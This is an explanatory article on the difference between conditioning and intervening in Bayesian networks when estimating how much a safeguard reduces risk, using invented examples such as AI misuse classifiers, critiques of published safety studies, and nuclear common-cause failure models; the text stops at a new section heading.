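# Conditioning versus intervening when estimating how much a safeguard reduces risk

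## Bayesian networks, safeguards, and the difference between seeing and doing

Conditioning and intervening are two operations on a probability model, and they often give different numbers. Conditioning on a variable means updating all the other probabilities after observing that the variable has a certain value. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, whatever would normally determine it, and working out what follows. The difference matters a great deal for safeguards, which are any measures meant to lower the chance or severity of harm, from a backup generator to a classifier that screens requests to an AI system for misuse. Conditioning on a safeguard gives the risk among systems that happen to have it, while intervening gives the risk a system would run if somebody gave it the safeguard.

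Analysts in ecology, shipping and the chemical industry have long used Bayesian networks to model risk, and some now want to do the same for AI. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using these networks to tell when AI has made cyber attacks intolerably dangerous. They expect a finished network to help answer, among other questions, which defensive measure reduces risk the most. Answering that question requires intervening, whereas the routine calculation in a Bayesian network is conditioning.

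### Variables, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables linked by arrows, together with a probability table for each variable. A variable is anything that can take one of several values, such as the season, the temperature of a device, or whether a company screens its users' requests. Each arrow runs from a parent variable to a child, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A child's table has one row for each combination of its parents' values, and each row gives the probabilities of the child's values. A variable without parents has a single row, which gives the overall probabilities of its values.

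Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, named Bayesian networks and developed much of their theory. His reason was partly psychological. In *Bayesian Networks*, Pearl (1985) observed that people can quickly and reliably judge how likely a patient with a given disease is to develop a certain complication, but do badly at judging the probability that many things are all true together. An analyst who builds a network has to make only the first kind of judgement. The network also needs far fewer numbers than a table of every combination. Ten yes/no variables can combine in 1,024 ways, but if no variable has more than three parents, their ten tables hold at most 80 rows in total.

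The small tables are enough to rebuild the whole. The joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values, is the product of each variable's table given its parents:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × P(x₂ | pa₂) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

Here pa₁ stands for the values of the parents of the first variable, and so on. The vertical bar means "given". The arrows that the analyst leaves out justify the multiplication, because they imply that a variable is independent of everything not downstream of it once the values of its parents are fixed. The standard illustration comes from *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 2011), an encyclopedia entry written in 1997. The season influences whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on, rain and sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. No arrow runs from season to slipperiness, because the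 season affects slipperiness only through wetness.

### A misuse classifier, with invented numbers

Three yes/no variables are enough to show how much conditioning and intervening can differ. H is whether an AI deployment is high-hazard, for instance because it gives anonymous users a capable model in a field where misuse does great damage. S is whether the deployment has a misuse classifier, a program that inspects requests and blocks the ones that look malicious. Y is whether serious misuse occurs within a year. Arrows run from H to S, because companies are more likely to install a classifier where they expect misuse, and from both H and S to Y.

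All the numbers are invented, and they describe no real company or product.

| Deployment | Share of all deployments | Chance of having a classifier | Serious misuse without a classifier | Serious misuse with a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-hazard | 30% | 90% | 20% | 8% |
| Other | 70% | 20% | 2% | 1% |

This grid combines the network's three tables, with P(H) in the first column of numbers, P(S | H) in the second, and P(Y | H, S) in the last two. The classifier cuts the risk from 20% to 8% in high-hazard deployments and from 2% to 1% in the others.

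H is a confounder, a common cause of having the safeguard and of the harm, because it makes a classifier more likely and separately makes misuse more likely.

The joint distribution is the product P(H) × P(S | H) × P(Y | H, S). It divides the deployments into four groups and gives the amount of serious misuse each contributes.

| Group | Share of all deployments | Share that suffers serious misuse |
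|---|---|---|
| High-hazard, classifier | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.27 × 0.08 = 0.0216 |
| High-hazard, no classifier | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.0060 |
| Other, classifier | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 × 0.01 = 0.0014 |
| Other, no classifier | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.56 × 0.02 = 0.0112 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.0402 |

About 4% of all deployments therefore suffer serious misuse in a year, some with a classifier and some without.

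### Seeing: the risk where a classifier is present

Conditioning narrows the set of cases under consideration without changing anything in the world. Gutmann's (2025) University of Edinburgh lecture slides, *Actions and their Effects*, describe three steps: take all the outcomes that the process generates, keep those that agree with the observation, and rescale their probabilities so that they add up to one.

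Suppose, then, that an analyst learns that a deployment has a classifier and learns nothing else about it. Two of the four groups survive the filter. Together they make up 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41 of all deployments, and the misuse among them comes to 0.0216 + 0.0014 = 0.0230. Hence

P(Y | S) = 0.0230 / 0.41 = 0.056, or 5.6%.

For a deployment without a classifier, the surviving groups make up 0.03 + 0.56 = 0.59 of the total, and their misuse comes to 0.0060 + 0.0112 = 0.0172:

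P(Y | not S) = 0.0172 / 0.59 = 0.029, or 2.9%.

The classifier reduces serious misuse in every row of the tables. But in the overall figures calculated from those tables, deployments with a classifier suffer serious misuse almost twice as often as deployments without one. Someone who mistook this difference for the classifier's effect would conclude that it does harm and might recommend switching it off.

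The reason is that seeing whether a deployment has a classifier changes the probability of H. Conditioning carries information against the arrows as well as along them, so learning about an effect changes the probability of its causes. The chance that a deployment is high-hazard is 30% before the analyst looks. It rises to 0.27 / 0.41, or 66%, if the analyst sees a classifier, and falls to 0.03 / 0.59, or 5%, if there is none. The presence of a classifier is therefore a fairly strong sign of a dangerous deployment.

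The 5.6% is correct for predicting risk. An insurer should use it to price a policy for a company if all it knows is that the company runs a classifier, and so should an inspector who wants to visit the deployments most likely to go wrong. Using it to decide whether to install a classifier is a mistake.

### Doing: the risk if somebody installs one

*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013; written in 1994) uses the classic example of a barometer to show the difference between conditioning and intervening. Someone may observe that the barometer reads x, or may force it to read x. Conditioning treats both as the same event, so both would change the probability of a storm by the same amount. But forcing the reading gives no evidence about the weather.

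Pushing a barometer's needle disconnects it from the air pressure. Similarly, intervening on a variable in a Bayesian network means deleting the variable's own table, which describes how its value normally comes about, and fixing the variable at the chosen value. This removes the arrows into the variable but leaves the arrows out of it and all other tables unchanged. In the sprinkler network, someone who finds the sprinkler on can infer that the season is probably dry and that it has probably not rained, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about either, so the calculation should leave the probabilities of both unchanged.

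Pearl writes the result with a special symbol. P(Y | S) is the probability of Y given that S is present, and P(Y | do(S)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets S to be present. The general rule, the truncated product formula, is the product for the joint distribution with one factor missing:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xₖ = xₖ)) = the product of P(xᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable except Xₖ

The formula applies to combinations in which Xₖ has the value set by the intervention, and every other combination has probability zero. An analyst who sets several variables at once removes the factor for each of them.

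In the classifier example the full product is P(H) × P(S | H) × P(Y | H, S). To intervene on S is to strike out the middle factor:

P(H, Y | do(S)) = P(H) × P(Y | H, S)

Adding up the two kinds of deployment gives the risk if every deployment had a classifier:

P(Y | do(S)) = 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.024 + 0.007 = 0.031, or 3.1%.

If none had one, the risk would be

P(Y | do(not S)) = 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.060 + 0.014 = 0.074, or 7.4%.

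The classifier lowers the risk by 4.3 percentage points, which is a cut of 58%.

| | With a classifier | Without a classifier | Apparent effect of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 5.6% | 2.9% | Risk almost doubles |
| Doing | 3.1% | 7.4% | Risk falls by 58% |

Intervening removes the factor P(S | H), so we can check this answer by dividing that factor out of the joint distribution. High-hazard deployments with a classifier contribute 0.0216 to the probability of serious misuse. They make up 90% of high-hazard deployments, so if all high-hazard deployments had classifiers, the contribution would be 0.0216 / 0.9 = 0.024. Other deployments with a classifier contribute 0.0014 and make up 20% of deployments that are not high-hazard, so the same calculation gives 0.0014 / 0.2 = 0.007. The sum is again 0.031.

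A third method works in software that offers only conditioning. Pearl shows that one can give the variable an extra parent, a switch with one setting for "idle" and one for each value an intervention could impose. While the switch is idle, the variable follows its original table. When the switch is set to "install a classifier", S is present with probability 1 whatever the value of H. Ordinary conditioning on that setting then returns 3.1%, because the switch, unlike the classifier, is unrelated to how hazardous the deployment is.

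The do symbol can mislead readers into treating do(S) as another observation to condition on. In P(Y | S), S is an event to which the model already gives a probability, 0.41. In P(Y | do(S)), do(S) marks a change to the model, and the probability of Y comes from the changed version. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) suggests that a subscript on the P might be more accurate, though the entry uses Pearl's notation.

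### Where the formula comes from and what it assumes

Pearl gave the formula its place in the theory of networks, and he credits others for earlier work. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995), he traces the idea of "wiping out" an equation to represent an intervention to Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, who proposed it in 1960. James Robins had an equivalent formula in 1986. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved a more general theorem in 1993, and reported that Stephen Fienberg had independently conjectured the formula in a seminar two years earlier. The formula therefore has several names, including truncated factorization formula, g-formula and manipulated density (*Verifying formulas for interventional distributions*, 2026).

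The formula depends on the empirical assumption that an outsider can change one table without changing the others. Pearl justifies this on the grounds that each variable, together with its parents, represents a separate physical mechanism. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, explain what the assumption implies for a network of this shape. In the classifier example, the share of high-hazard deployments must be the same before and after the intervention, because the classifier does not affect what makes a deployment hazardous. The risk of misuse for a given hazard and classifier must also be the same whether the company chose the classifier or someone else imposed it.

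Either equality can fail. Companies that have to run a classifier might feel safe enough to open their models to riskier uses, and then the 30% would no longer hold. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell call such things side effects of the intervention. Their example is a patient whom doctors force to take a drug despite a religious objection, and who may not recover as a willing patient would. An analyst who expects a side effect has to add it to the model explicitly. Deleting a table also gives the right answer only in a causal Bayesian network, one whose arrows still hold when somebody sets the variables from outside.

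### Why the two answers part

Both calculations use the same four risks (20%, 8%, 2% and 1%) but weight them differently. Conditioning gets 5.6% by mixing the 8% and the 1% in the proportions 66 to 34, the mix among deployments with classifiers, and 2.9% by mixing the 20% and the 2% in the proportions 5 to 95, the mix among deployments without them. It therefore compares a mostly dangerous population that has protection with an almost entirely harmless one that doesn't. Intervening uses 30 to 70, the mix among all deployments, on both sides, so only the classifier differs.

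The reversal arises because developers use classifiers where the hazard is high. The same thing happens wherever people choose protection in response to danger. Pearl opens his 1995 paper with farmers who insist on deciding which plots to fumigate against eelworms, and who base the decision on how bad the worms were the year before. A simple comparison of crop yields would mix the fumigant's effect with differences between the plots the farmers chose to treat and the ones they didn't, and more data of the same kind would not reduce this bias.

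The same pattern appears in real records. Gutmann uses hospital data from 1986 on two procedures for removing kidney stones, with 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet open surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Surgeons had sent most of the hard cases to open surgery, where 263 of the 350 patients had large stones, against 80 of the 350 in the other group. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Gutmann then computes the effect of assigning each treatment with the adjustment formula, the same weighting used in the classifier example, and open surgery comes out ahead, at 83% against 78%.

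A common cause can also produce an association between two things when neither affects the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine; on other days the chance of each is 10%. Bananas do not affect her migraines. But the probability of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats a banana and about 12% on days when she does not. If she instead decides whether to eat one regardless of what her body inclines her to do, the probability is 26% either way. If the banana in this example were a safeguard, the records would show a strong association between the safeguard and harm, even though the safeguard had no effect.

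Seeing and doing give the same answer in two cases. The first is when no arrow points into the safeguard. If a lottery handed out classifiers, so that high-hazard and other deployments had the same 41% chance of getting one, then 30% of the deployments with classifiers would be high-hazard, the same share as among all deployments, and conditioning would directly give the correct risks of 3.1% with a classifier and 7.4% without. Randomised experiments work for this reason. The second case is when the analyst already knows the values of the safeguard's parents. Once H is known, it does not matter whether a company chose its classifier or a regulator imposed it. The operator of a deployment known to be high-hazard can read the risks straight from the table, 20% without a classifier and 8% with one, and use them both to describe existing deployments and to predict the effect of adding a classifier.

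Jackson and colleagues describe "what-if" scenarios in which developers or policymakers enter a state for each node (variable) in a network and watch how the risk changes. If the scenario fixes both the hazard of the deployment and the presence of the classifier, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. If the user enters only "classifier present" as evidence and leaves the hazard open, inference runs backwards along the arrow to H, the deployment is inferred to be probably dangerous, and the estimated risk is 5.6%. To get 3.1%, the user first has to overwrite the classifier's probability table so that "present" has probability 1 in both rows.

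## How treating a safeguard as evidence misstates its effect

Bayesian network software makes conditioning easy. In Netica, for example, clicking on one state of a node sets that state to 100% and updates the probabilities of the other nodes. An analyst might click "present" for a safeguard, see the probability of harm fall from, say, 5% to 2%, and report that the safeguard cuts risk by 60%. But the click enters an observation, so the 2% also reflects whatever the safeguard's presence reveals about the system.

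### Setting a node to 100%

*Interventions and counterfactuals*, a documentation page for the free R package bnlearn, describes a command that removes the arrows into a node before fixing its value, and compares this with entering the value as evidence in a network of ten variables. The probability that the ninth variable is below 3 is 0.13 when the eighth is entered as evidence at 6.9, and 0.46 when the eighth is set to 6.9 by intervention. No chain of arrows leads from the eighth variable to the ninth, so setting the eighth does not affect the ninth, and 0.46 is also the probability with no evidence or intervention. The whole difference arises because the seventh variable is a parent of both.

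Engineers were slow to use the distinction between conditioning and intervening. Ruiz-Tagle (2021), in *Exploiting the capabilities of bayesian networks for engineering risk assessment*, found that engineers had used Bayesian networks widely for a decade, mostly to identify contributing factors and to run scenarios by entering evidence, but had yet to explore reasoning about interventions. *Exploiting Causal Reasoning to Improve the Quantitative Risk Assessment of Engineering Systems*, a University of Maryland dissertation, goes further and claims that risk decisions using these networks rest solely on association. Both judgements come from people proposing the missing method and may be a little sweeping. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, sorted a dozen earlier papers on networks in safety analysis. Five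 reasoned causally, four used arrows to represent causes but drew only correlational conclusions, and three used correlation for both the arrows and the conclusions.

*A novel probabilistic approach to counterfactual reasoning in system safety* (Ruiz-Tagle, Lopez-Droguett and Groth, 2022) gives an example of conditioning and one of intervening. When an untrained excavator is at work, the chance of damage to underground utilities is 0.5. Training an excavator cuts the expected damage by 50%. A manager deciding whether to pay for training needs the second figure, which conditioning on evidence does not supply.

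The habit of treating a safeguard as evidence may come from fault trees, an older method in which it caused no error. A fault tree traces a system's failure back to combinations of basic events, and the standard calculation assumes that those events are independent. Gansch and colleagues point out that conditioning on a cause and intervening on it give the same answer under that assumption. Engineers rank basic events with measures such as risk reduction worth, which is the probability of system failure divided by the probability of system failure given that the event does not occur. The denominator is a conditional probability, but in a fault tree an engineer can safely read the ratio as the benefit of eliminating the event.

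This reading can be wrong when the basic events influence one another. Gansch and colleagues modelled a hypothetical perception system for automated driving, with two sensors, both as a fault tree and as a causal Bayesian network. In the network, dense traffic makes it more likely that something hides an object from one sensor and also degrades the other sensor. The standard measure of how sensitive system failure is to hidden objects was about 30% higher in the network than in the fault tree, mainly because of this common cause.

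In *Selecting Strategies to Reduce High-Risk Unsafe Work Behaviors*, Ghasemi, Kalatpour and colleagues (2017) used the 100% method to choose a safeguard. A safety officer at a power plant construction site in Iran made about 1,960 observations of workers who did not know they were being watched, and recorded whether each worker was doing something that could cause immediate serious injury, such as working at height without a harness. Three safety experts drew the network, and Netica estimated its tables from the data. Overall, 24.8% of the observed acts were dangerous. With training set to its top state (five or more safety courses), the figure was 12.3%. The researchers concluded that holding more courses could reduce the rate to 12.3%.

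The calculation gave the rate among workers who had already attended five or more courses. A training drive would produce the same rate if those workers differed from the others in no other way. But the network has an arrow from previous accidents to training, because the company requires workers who have had an accident to attend more courses, and another from previous accidents to behaviour. Workers who have had a major accident act dangerously about a third more often than average. The well-trained group therefore contains more than its share of risky workers, which probably makes the calculation understate the effect of training. This error is likely to be small, since only about 4% of the workers had had a major accident. Causes outside the network could matter more and push the estimate the other way. For example, the network has no node for foremen, and a foreman who sends the crew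 to every course probably also insists on harnesses.

The same procedure ranked marital status third among eight influences on behaviour, behind training and experience. Married workers acted dangerously 22.3% of the time and unmarried workers 32%. Ghasemi and colleagues attributed this to social support, but did not recommend marriage as a safety measure. The calculation was the same as for training, so treating training but not marriage as a way to reduce dangerous behaviour relies on common sense rather than on the calculation.

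### Safeguards that careful organisations choose

In the misuse-classifier example, companies installed the safeguard where the hazard was high, so conditioning made it look harmful. It is at least as plausible for conditioning to overstate a safeguard's benefit, because careful developers adopt more safeguards and also have fewer accidents for other reasons, such as better staff and more testing. The following numbers are invented.

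| Developers | Share of all developers | Chance of having safeguard S | Yearly risk of harm without S | Yearly risk of harm with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 80% | 2% | 1% |
| Other | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

S halves the risk for everyone. Half of all developers have it, 40% being careful developers and 10% others. Conditioning gives

P(Y | S) = (0.4 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05) / 0.5 = 1.8%

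P(Y | not S) = (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10) / 0.5 = 8.4%

which looks like a cut of 79%. Intervening weights the two kinds of developer equally on both sides:

P(Y | do(S)) = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 3%

P(Y | do(not S)) = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 6%

This gives the true cut of 50%.

The other 29 points arise because developers who have S tend to be at lower risk even without it. If S did nothing, they would still suffer harm at a rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%, against 8.4% for developers who lack it, so S would appear to cut risk by 57%.

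Suppose a regulator relies on the 79% and makes S compulsory. In a population of 1,000 developers, the 500 that lack S have 42 harmful incidents a year. The regulator expects their rate to fall to 1.8%, the rate of the developers that already have S, which would mean 9 incidents a year. But S halves their risk, so they have 21. Most of them were not careful before the rule, and the rule changes only whether they have S.

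An analyst who clicks "present" for S might instead compare the result with the untouched network, where the risk is 5.1%. The risk then appears to fall to 1.8%, a 65% reduction. Giving S to everyone would lower it only to 3.0%, a 41% reduction, so this comparison also overstates the effect of S.

Confusing association with effect can also lead an engineer to choose the wrong measure. Gansch and colleagues give an example of a car camera that detects objects, where weather affects both how bright the objects are and how well the software detects them. Across all conditions, brighter objects are detected better. But when the mix of weather stays the same, high brightness itself makes detection worse. An engineer who trusted the correlation would add a step that brightens the images, and the share of objects missed would rise from 5.5% to 5.66%. An engineer who used the intervention results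 would shift the images towards medium brightness, and the share would fall to 5.39%. The differences are small, but the brightening step would cost money and make the car less safe.

### Reading the network backwards

An analyst can also click on the harm node, set it to "accident", and see which causes become probable. This is a sound way to diagnose an accident that nobody can yet explain, but it is a mistake to use these results to decide what to control.

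Suppose factor A is present in 80% of cases and multiplies the risk of an accident by 1.1, while factor B is present in 5% of cases and multiplies it by 6. The factors are independent of each other and share no causes with the accident. If r is the risk without A, the average risk is 0.8 × 1.1r + 0.2 × r = 1.08r. Cases with A account for 0.88 / 1.08 = 81% of accidents, but removing A would lower the risk by only 7%, from 1.08r to r. By the same calculation, the average risk is 1.25 times the risk without B.

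| Factor | Present in all cases | Multiplies risk by | Present in cases with an accident | Cut in risk from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1.1 | 81% | 7% |
| B | 5% | 6 | 24% | 20% |

An analyst who ranks the factors by their probability given an accident would spend the budget on A, which is common among accidents mostly because it is common everywhere. Removing B would prevent nearly three times as many accidents as removing A.

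Nor does it work to rank factors by how much their probability rises. A factor that is present in one case in a thousand and multiplies risk by 20 becomes nearly 20 times as probable after an accident, going from 0.1% to 2.0%, yet removing it cuts risk by less than 2%. The right figure combines how common the factor is among accidents with how strongly it acts. If the factor multiplies risk by m and has no common cause with the accident,

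cut in risk = P(factor | accident) × (1 − 1/m)

For B this is 0.24 × 5/6 = 20%. The formula requires both the probability given an accident and a second number, which has to come from knowledge of the factor's effect.

Qie and Yan (2022), in *A Causation Analysis of Chinese Subway Construction Accidents*, ranked factors in this backward way. They took 130 accidents from investigation reports, 21 of them severe, and built a network linking severity to 17 factors. Then they set severity to "high" and read off the probability of each factor. They wrote that factors with a large probability after this step have a greater impact and should be the focus of control. The four highest were management's lack of attention to safety, inadequate project supervision, violations of technical regulations, and disorder in managing staff. Management's lack of attention had the highest probability, but it also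 had the highest probability before they set severity to "high". Its correlation with severity was only the twelfth strongest of the 17, so it looks much like factor A.

Qie and Yan also ran a sensitivity analysis, which changes the network's probabilities slightly and records how much the result moves. It identified six factors, including faulty equipment kept in service, difficult ground conditions and poor emergency handling, none of which was among the four. Qie and Yan recommend action on both lists and do not explain why the lists differ. Sensitivity analysis comes closer to estimating the effect of an intervention, because it measures how much severity responds to each factor, but it still relies on the arrows being causal. Since every record is an accident, the network can at best show what makes an accident severe, and cannot show what would have prevented it.

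Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Bayesian network modeling in identification of dangerous driving behavior*, used Netica to analyze records of vehicle movements on a Los Angeles highway. When they set abrupt acceleration and braking to its middle level, the probability of a high-risk classification rose from 38.5% to 57.7%. They accurately called this risk prediction. When they then set risk to 100%, the probability of persistent driving on or near a lane line rose from 24.9% to 64.7%. They called this step causal inference, named line driving as the most likely cause of the risk, and offered the result as a basis for preventing dangerous driving.

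By Bayes' theorem, the paper's figures imply that the probability of high risk given persistent line driving is 0.647 × 0.385 / 0.249, or 100%. No real cause of road danger is that reliable. More likely, the definition of "high risk" included line driving, so conditioning on high risk mostly recovered part of that definition. The 64.7% would then not indicate how many crashes a lane-keeping device would prevent.

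Entering the harm as evidence cannot identify its cause, because the software doesn't show which of two variables influences the other. In a two-variable example from Gansch and colleagues, low light makes a camera miss objects, and entering evidence on either variable changes the probabilities of the other.

### Subtracting the wrong number

Sridar (2025), in *Modeling Interdependent Cybersecurity Threats Using Bayesian Networks*, correctly intervened rather than conditioned but still misstated the effects. The network models attacks on a car's infotainment system that could compromise safety-critical functions, and it gives that outcome a probability of 93.48% without any intervention. Sridar forced each of 17 threats to occur, one at a time, and calculated P(compromise | do(threat)). Forcing attacker control of the CAN bus, the wiring over which a car's control units exchange messages,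 raised the probability to 97.11%, an increase of about 3.6 percentage points. But Sridar subtracted 64.43%, the probability that attackers gain control of the bus, from 97.11% and reported that forcing this threat increases the risk by over 32%.

The subtraction compares the probabilities of two different events, which distorts the ranking. Every forced threat gives a compromise risk between 93.7% and 97.1%, so a threat scores high in Sridar's table largely because it is improbable. Disruption of vehicle functions ranks 15th of 17 in that table, but second when measured against 93.48%.

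Someone choosing a safeguard also needs to know the risk when an intervention removes the threat. For command tampering, we can calculate this from Sridar's figures. The probability of tampering is 67%, and the risk of compromise with tampering is 95.05%. The threat has no parents in the network, so the overall risk of 93.48% is a weighted average of the risk with tampering and the risk without it. Solving 0.67 × 95.05 + 0.33 × x = 93.48 gives x ≈ 90.3. According to this model, a control that stopped all command tampering would lower the risk of compromise by about 3 points, whereas the published table lists an "increase in risk" of 28.

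### Back-door paths and when seeing equals doing

Whether entering a safeguard as evidence gives its effect depends on back-door paths. A back-door path is a route of association between the safeguard and the harm that starts with an arrow into the safeguard. In the construction-site network, one such path runs from training back to previous accidents and forward to unsafe behaviour. Among the invented developers, one runs from S back to carefulness and forward to harm. The safeguard's effects follow arrows out of it, so association along a back-door path is not part of its effect.

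A path is open if association can flow along it, as it does through a common cause whose value is unknown. Holding the common cause fixed closes the path. A path is also closed if two of its arrows point into the same variable, as the arrows from hazard and classifier point into misuse in the earlier example. Conditioning on that variable, or on anything downstream of it, opens the path. For example, two unrelated causes of accidents become associated when an analyst looks only at accidents, which is one source of bias in incident databases.

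If no back-door path is open between the safeguard S and the harm Y, P(Y | S) equals P(Y | do(S)). Pearl proves this as one of the three rules of his calculus of actions. To check the condition, an analyst deletes from the causal graph the arrows that leave the safeguard. If the safeguard and the harm are then independent, their only association ran through the deleted arrows, so the analyst may use P(Y | S) in place of P(Y | do(S)).

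The rule covers the two cases from the classifier example, a safeguard without parents and one whose parents' values are known. It also covers a safeguard whose parents' values are unknown, if those parents influence the harm only through the safeguard. For example, if some companies get a misuse classifier free with their cloud contract, and the contract doesn't affect misuse in any other way, conditioning still gives the right effect even though the contract influences who has the classifier.

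All this assumes that the network contains every common cause of the safeguard and the harm. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* describes such a network as closed under common causes. If a common cause is left out, conditioning can appear to give the safeguard's effect when it doesn't. Suppose that an analyst of the invented developers has no data on carefulness, so she draws a single arrow from S to harm and takes the harm rates from the records, 1.8% with S and 8.4% without. S now has no parents, so conditioning on S and intervening on it both give a risk reduction of 79%. Using an intervention command doesn't correct the error, because there are no arrows into S for it to remove.

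A reversed arrow can also hide a back-door path. In Peng and colleagues' network, the table for driving style lists probabilities for each combination of abrupt acceleration and following distance, so the arrows run from those behaviours to style. It seems more natural that an aggressive style causes both hard braking and other risky driving. If so, a back-door path runs from hard braking through style to risk that the diagram does not show.

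To check a causal diagram by eye, you can cover the arrows that leave the safeguard, then try to trace a route from the safeguard to the harm along the remaining arrows, in either direction, turning back wherever two arrowheads meet. If there is a route and nobody has fixed a variable on it, conditioning on the safeguard will misstate its effect.

A user can run a similar test in the software by clicking "present", then "absent", and watching the nodes that are not downstream of the safeguard. An intervention can change only what is downstream, so if any other node changes, the network is treating the safeguard as evidence. In the example of the invented developers, the probability of carefulness falls from 80% to 20%. If a node that changes in this way can also influence the harm by a route that bypasses the safeguard, the change in the harm node is not the safeguard's effect.

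Neither test can detect a cause that is missing from the network. To find one, the analyst has to ask why some systems have the safeguard and others do not. If the reason is that some companies have good security teams, which would also prevent harm in other ways, the network needs a node for the quality of the security team.

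## A component that failed and a component taken out of service

Conditioning is the right operation when the question is what an event reveals. Suppose a nuclear plant has two emergency diesel generators, A and B, either of which can keep the reactor's cooling running if the grid fails, and A is unavailable. The chance that B fails depends on why A is unavailable. If A broke down, whatever broke it may affect B too, so B's failure probability has to rise. If operators switched A off for an overhaul scheduled months earlier, its absence is no evidence about B, and B's failure probability should stay the same.

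Engineers use the term common-cause failure for the failure of several components or safeguards from one shared cause, such as poor maintenance. A small network with invented numbers shows how the two situations differ. Arrows run from the quality of maintenance to the failure of A and to the failure of B, and no arrow joins the generators. Maintenance is poor at 2% of plants. A generator fails on 10.8% of the occasions when such a plant needs it, and on 0.8% of occasions at other plants. Overall,

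P(B fails) = 0.02 × 0.108 + 0.98 × 0.008 = 1%

If A breaks down, the chance that maintenance is poor rises from 2% to 0.02 × 0.108 / 0.01 = 21.6%, so

P(B fails | A failed) = 0.216 × 0.108 + 0.784 × 0.008 = 2.96%

Switching A off deliberately removes the arrow from maintenance into A, and with it the back-door path between the generators:

P(B fails | do(A off)) = 1%

Both figures are correct, and neither measures an effect of A on B, because A has none. An engineer deciding whether to trust B after A breaks down needs the 2.96%, and a manager deciding when to schedule an overhaul of A needs the 1%.

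The word "maintenance" in a logbook is not enough to determine which figure applies. If technicians shut A down because it had started to vibrate, the outage counts as a breakdown, since B may share the cause of the vibration.

### The alpha-factor model

Nuclear plant risk models rarely include a variable for maintenance quality. Instead, analysts use records of past failures to estimate how often similar components fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this with the alpha-factor model. For a pair of generators, the model uses three numbers. Qt is the probability that a given generator fails from any cause. α1 is the fraction of failure events that involve only one generator, and α2 is the fraction in which both fail from a common cause. If the records hold 100 failure events and both generators failed from a common cause in two of them, α2 is 2% and α1 is 98%.

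The model splits Qt into a part for each generator's own faults and a part for shared ones:

Q1 = α1Qt

Q2 = α2Qt

These formulas assume that operators test the two generators at different times. If operators test them together, the formula for Q2 gives a value about twice as large.

The plant loses both generators if each fails from its own fault or if a shared cause stops both. With Qt = 1%,

P(both fail) = (α1Qt)² + α2Qt = 0.0096% + 0.02% = 0.0296%

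Shared causes account for only 2% of failure events here, but for two thirds of the chance of losing both generators.

Once A is unavailable, the plant has no backup power if B fails. The probability that B fails depends on what the analyst knows about A.

| State of A | Probability that both are lost | With Qt = 1%, α2 = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | (α1Qt)² + α2Qt | 0.03% |
| Failed, and B may share the cause | α1Qt + α2 | 2.98% |
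| Failed from a cause that B cannot share | α1Qt | 0.98% |
| Out of service for planned work | α1Qt + α2Qt = Qt | 1.00% |

The formula in the second row is the one the NRC uses. Dividing P(both fail) by Qt, as the definition of conditional probability requires, gives α1²Qt + α2, or 2.96%, the same as in the maintenance network. The difference from the NRC's formula is negligible. The important change is that α2 is no longer multiplied by Qt, because a failure has certainly happened and the only doubt is whether it was shared.

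The last two rows differ slightly because the model assigns each failure to exactly one cause. If A failed from a fault of its own, no shared cause occurred, so B can fail only from its own faults. During a planned outage of A, a shared cause can still occur and make B fail, so B keeps its full failure probability, Qt.

The planned-outage rule comes from Kelly and Rasmuson (2008). Their paper, *Common-Cause Failure Analysis in Event Assessment*, describes the NRC's approach. They reason that removing a component from service does not change the total failure probability of the others. They restrict the rule to preventive maintenance and testing, not repairs to a component that has already failed. Their example has three generators, any one of which is enough, and each can fail either to start or to keep running.

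| State of one generator | Probability that the plant has no working generator | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.012% | 1 |
| Failed to start, cause may be shared | 0.54% | 43 times |
| Failed to start, cause not shared | 0.053% | 4.3 times |
| Out for planned maintenance or testing | 0.057% | 4.5 times |

The risk is nearly ten times as high after a breakdown as during a planned outage, although the plant has two generators left in both cases. Most of the 0.54% risk after a breakdown comes from the possibility that whatever stopped the first generator from starting will also stop the other two.

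By default, NRC analysts assume that a failure's cause may be shared. Kelly and Rasmuson report that an analyst can treat a failure as independent only with "clear and convincing evidence". The NRC's current handbook, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), keeps this default, which affects how analysts enter a failure in the agency's risk software. When an analyst sets the failure to TRUE, the program raises the probabilities of shared failures that involve the component. The handbook reserves the alternative, a probability of 1.0, for rare exceptions to the default. In its example of three generators that fail to keep running, the TRUE setting raises the common-cause probability from 0.010% to 0.39%. This software therefore has two ways to record that a component is down, unlike the programs in which a click always means an observation.

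### A network that includes the causes

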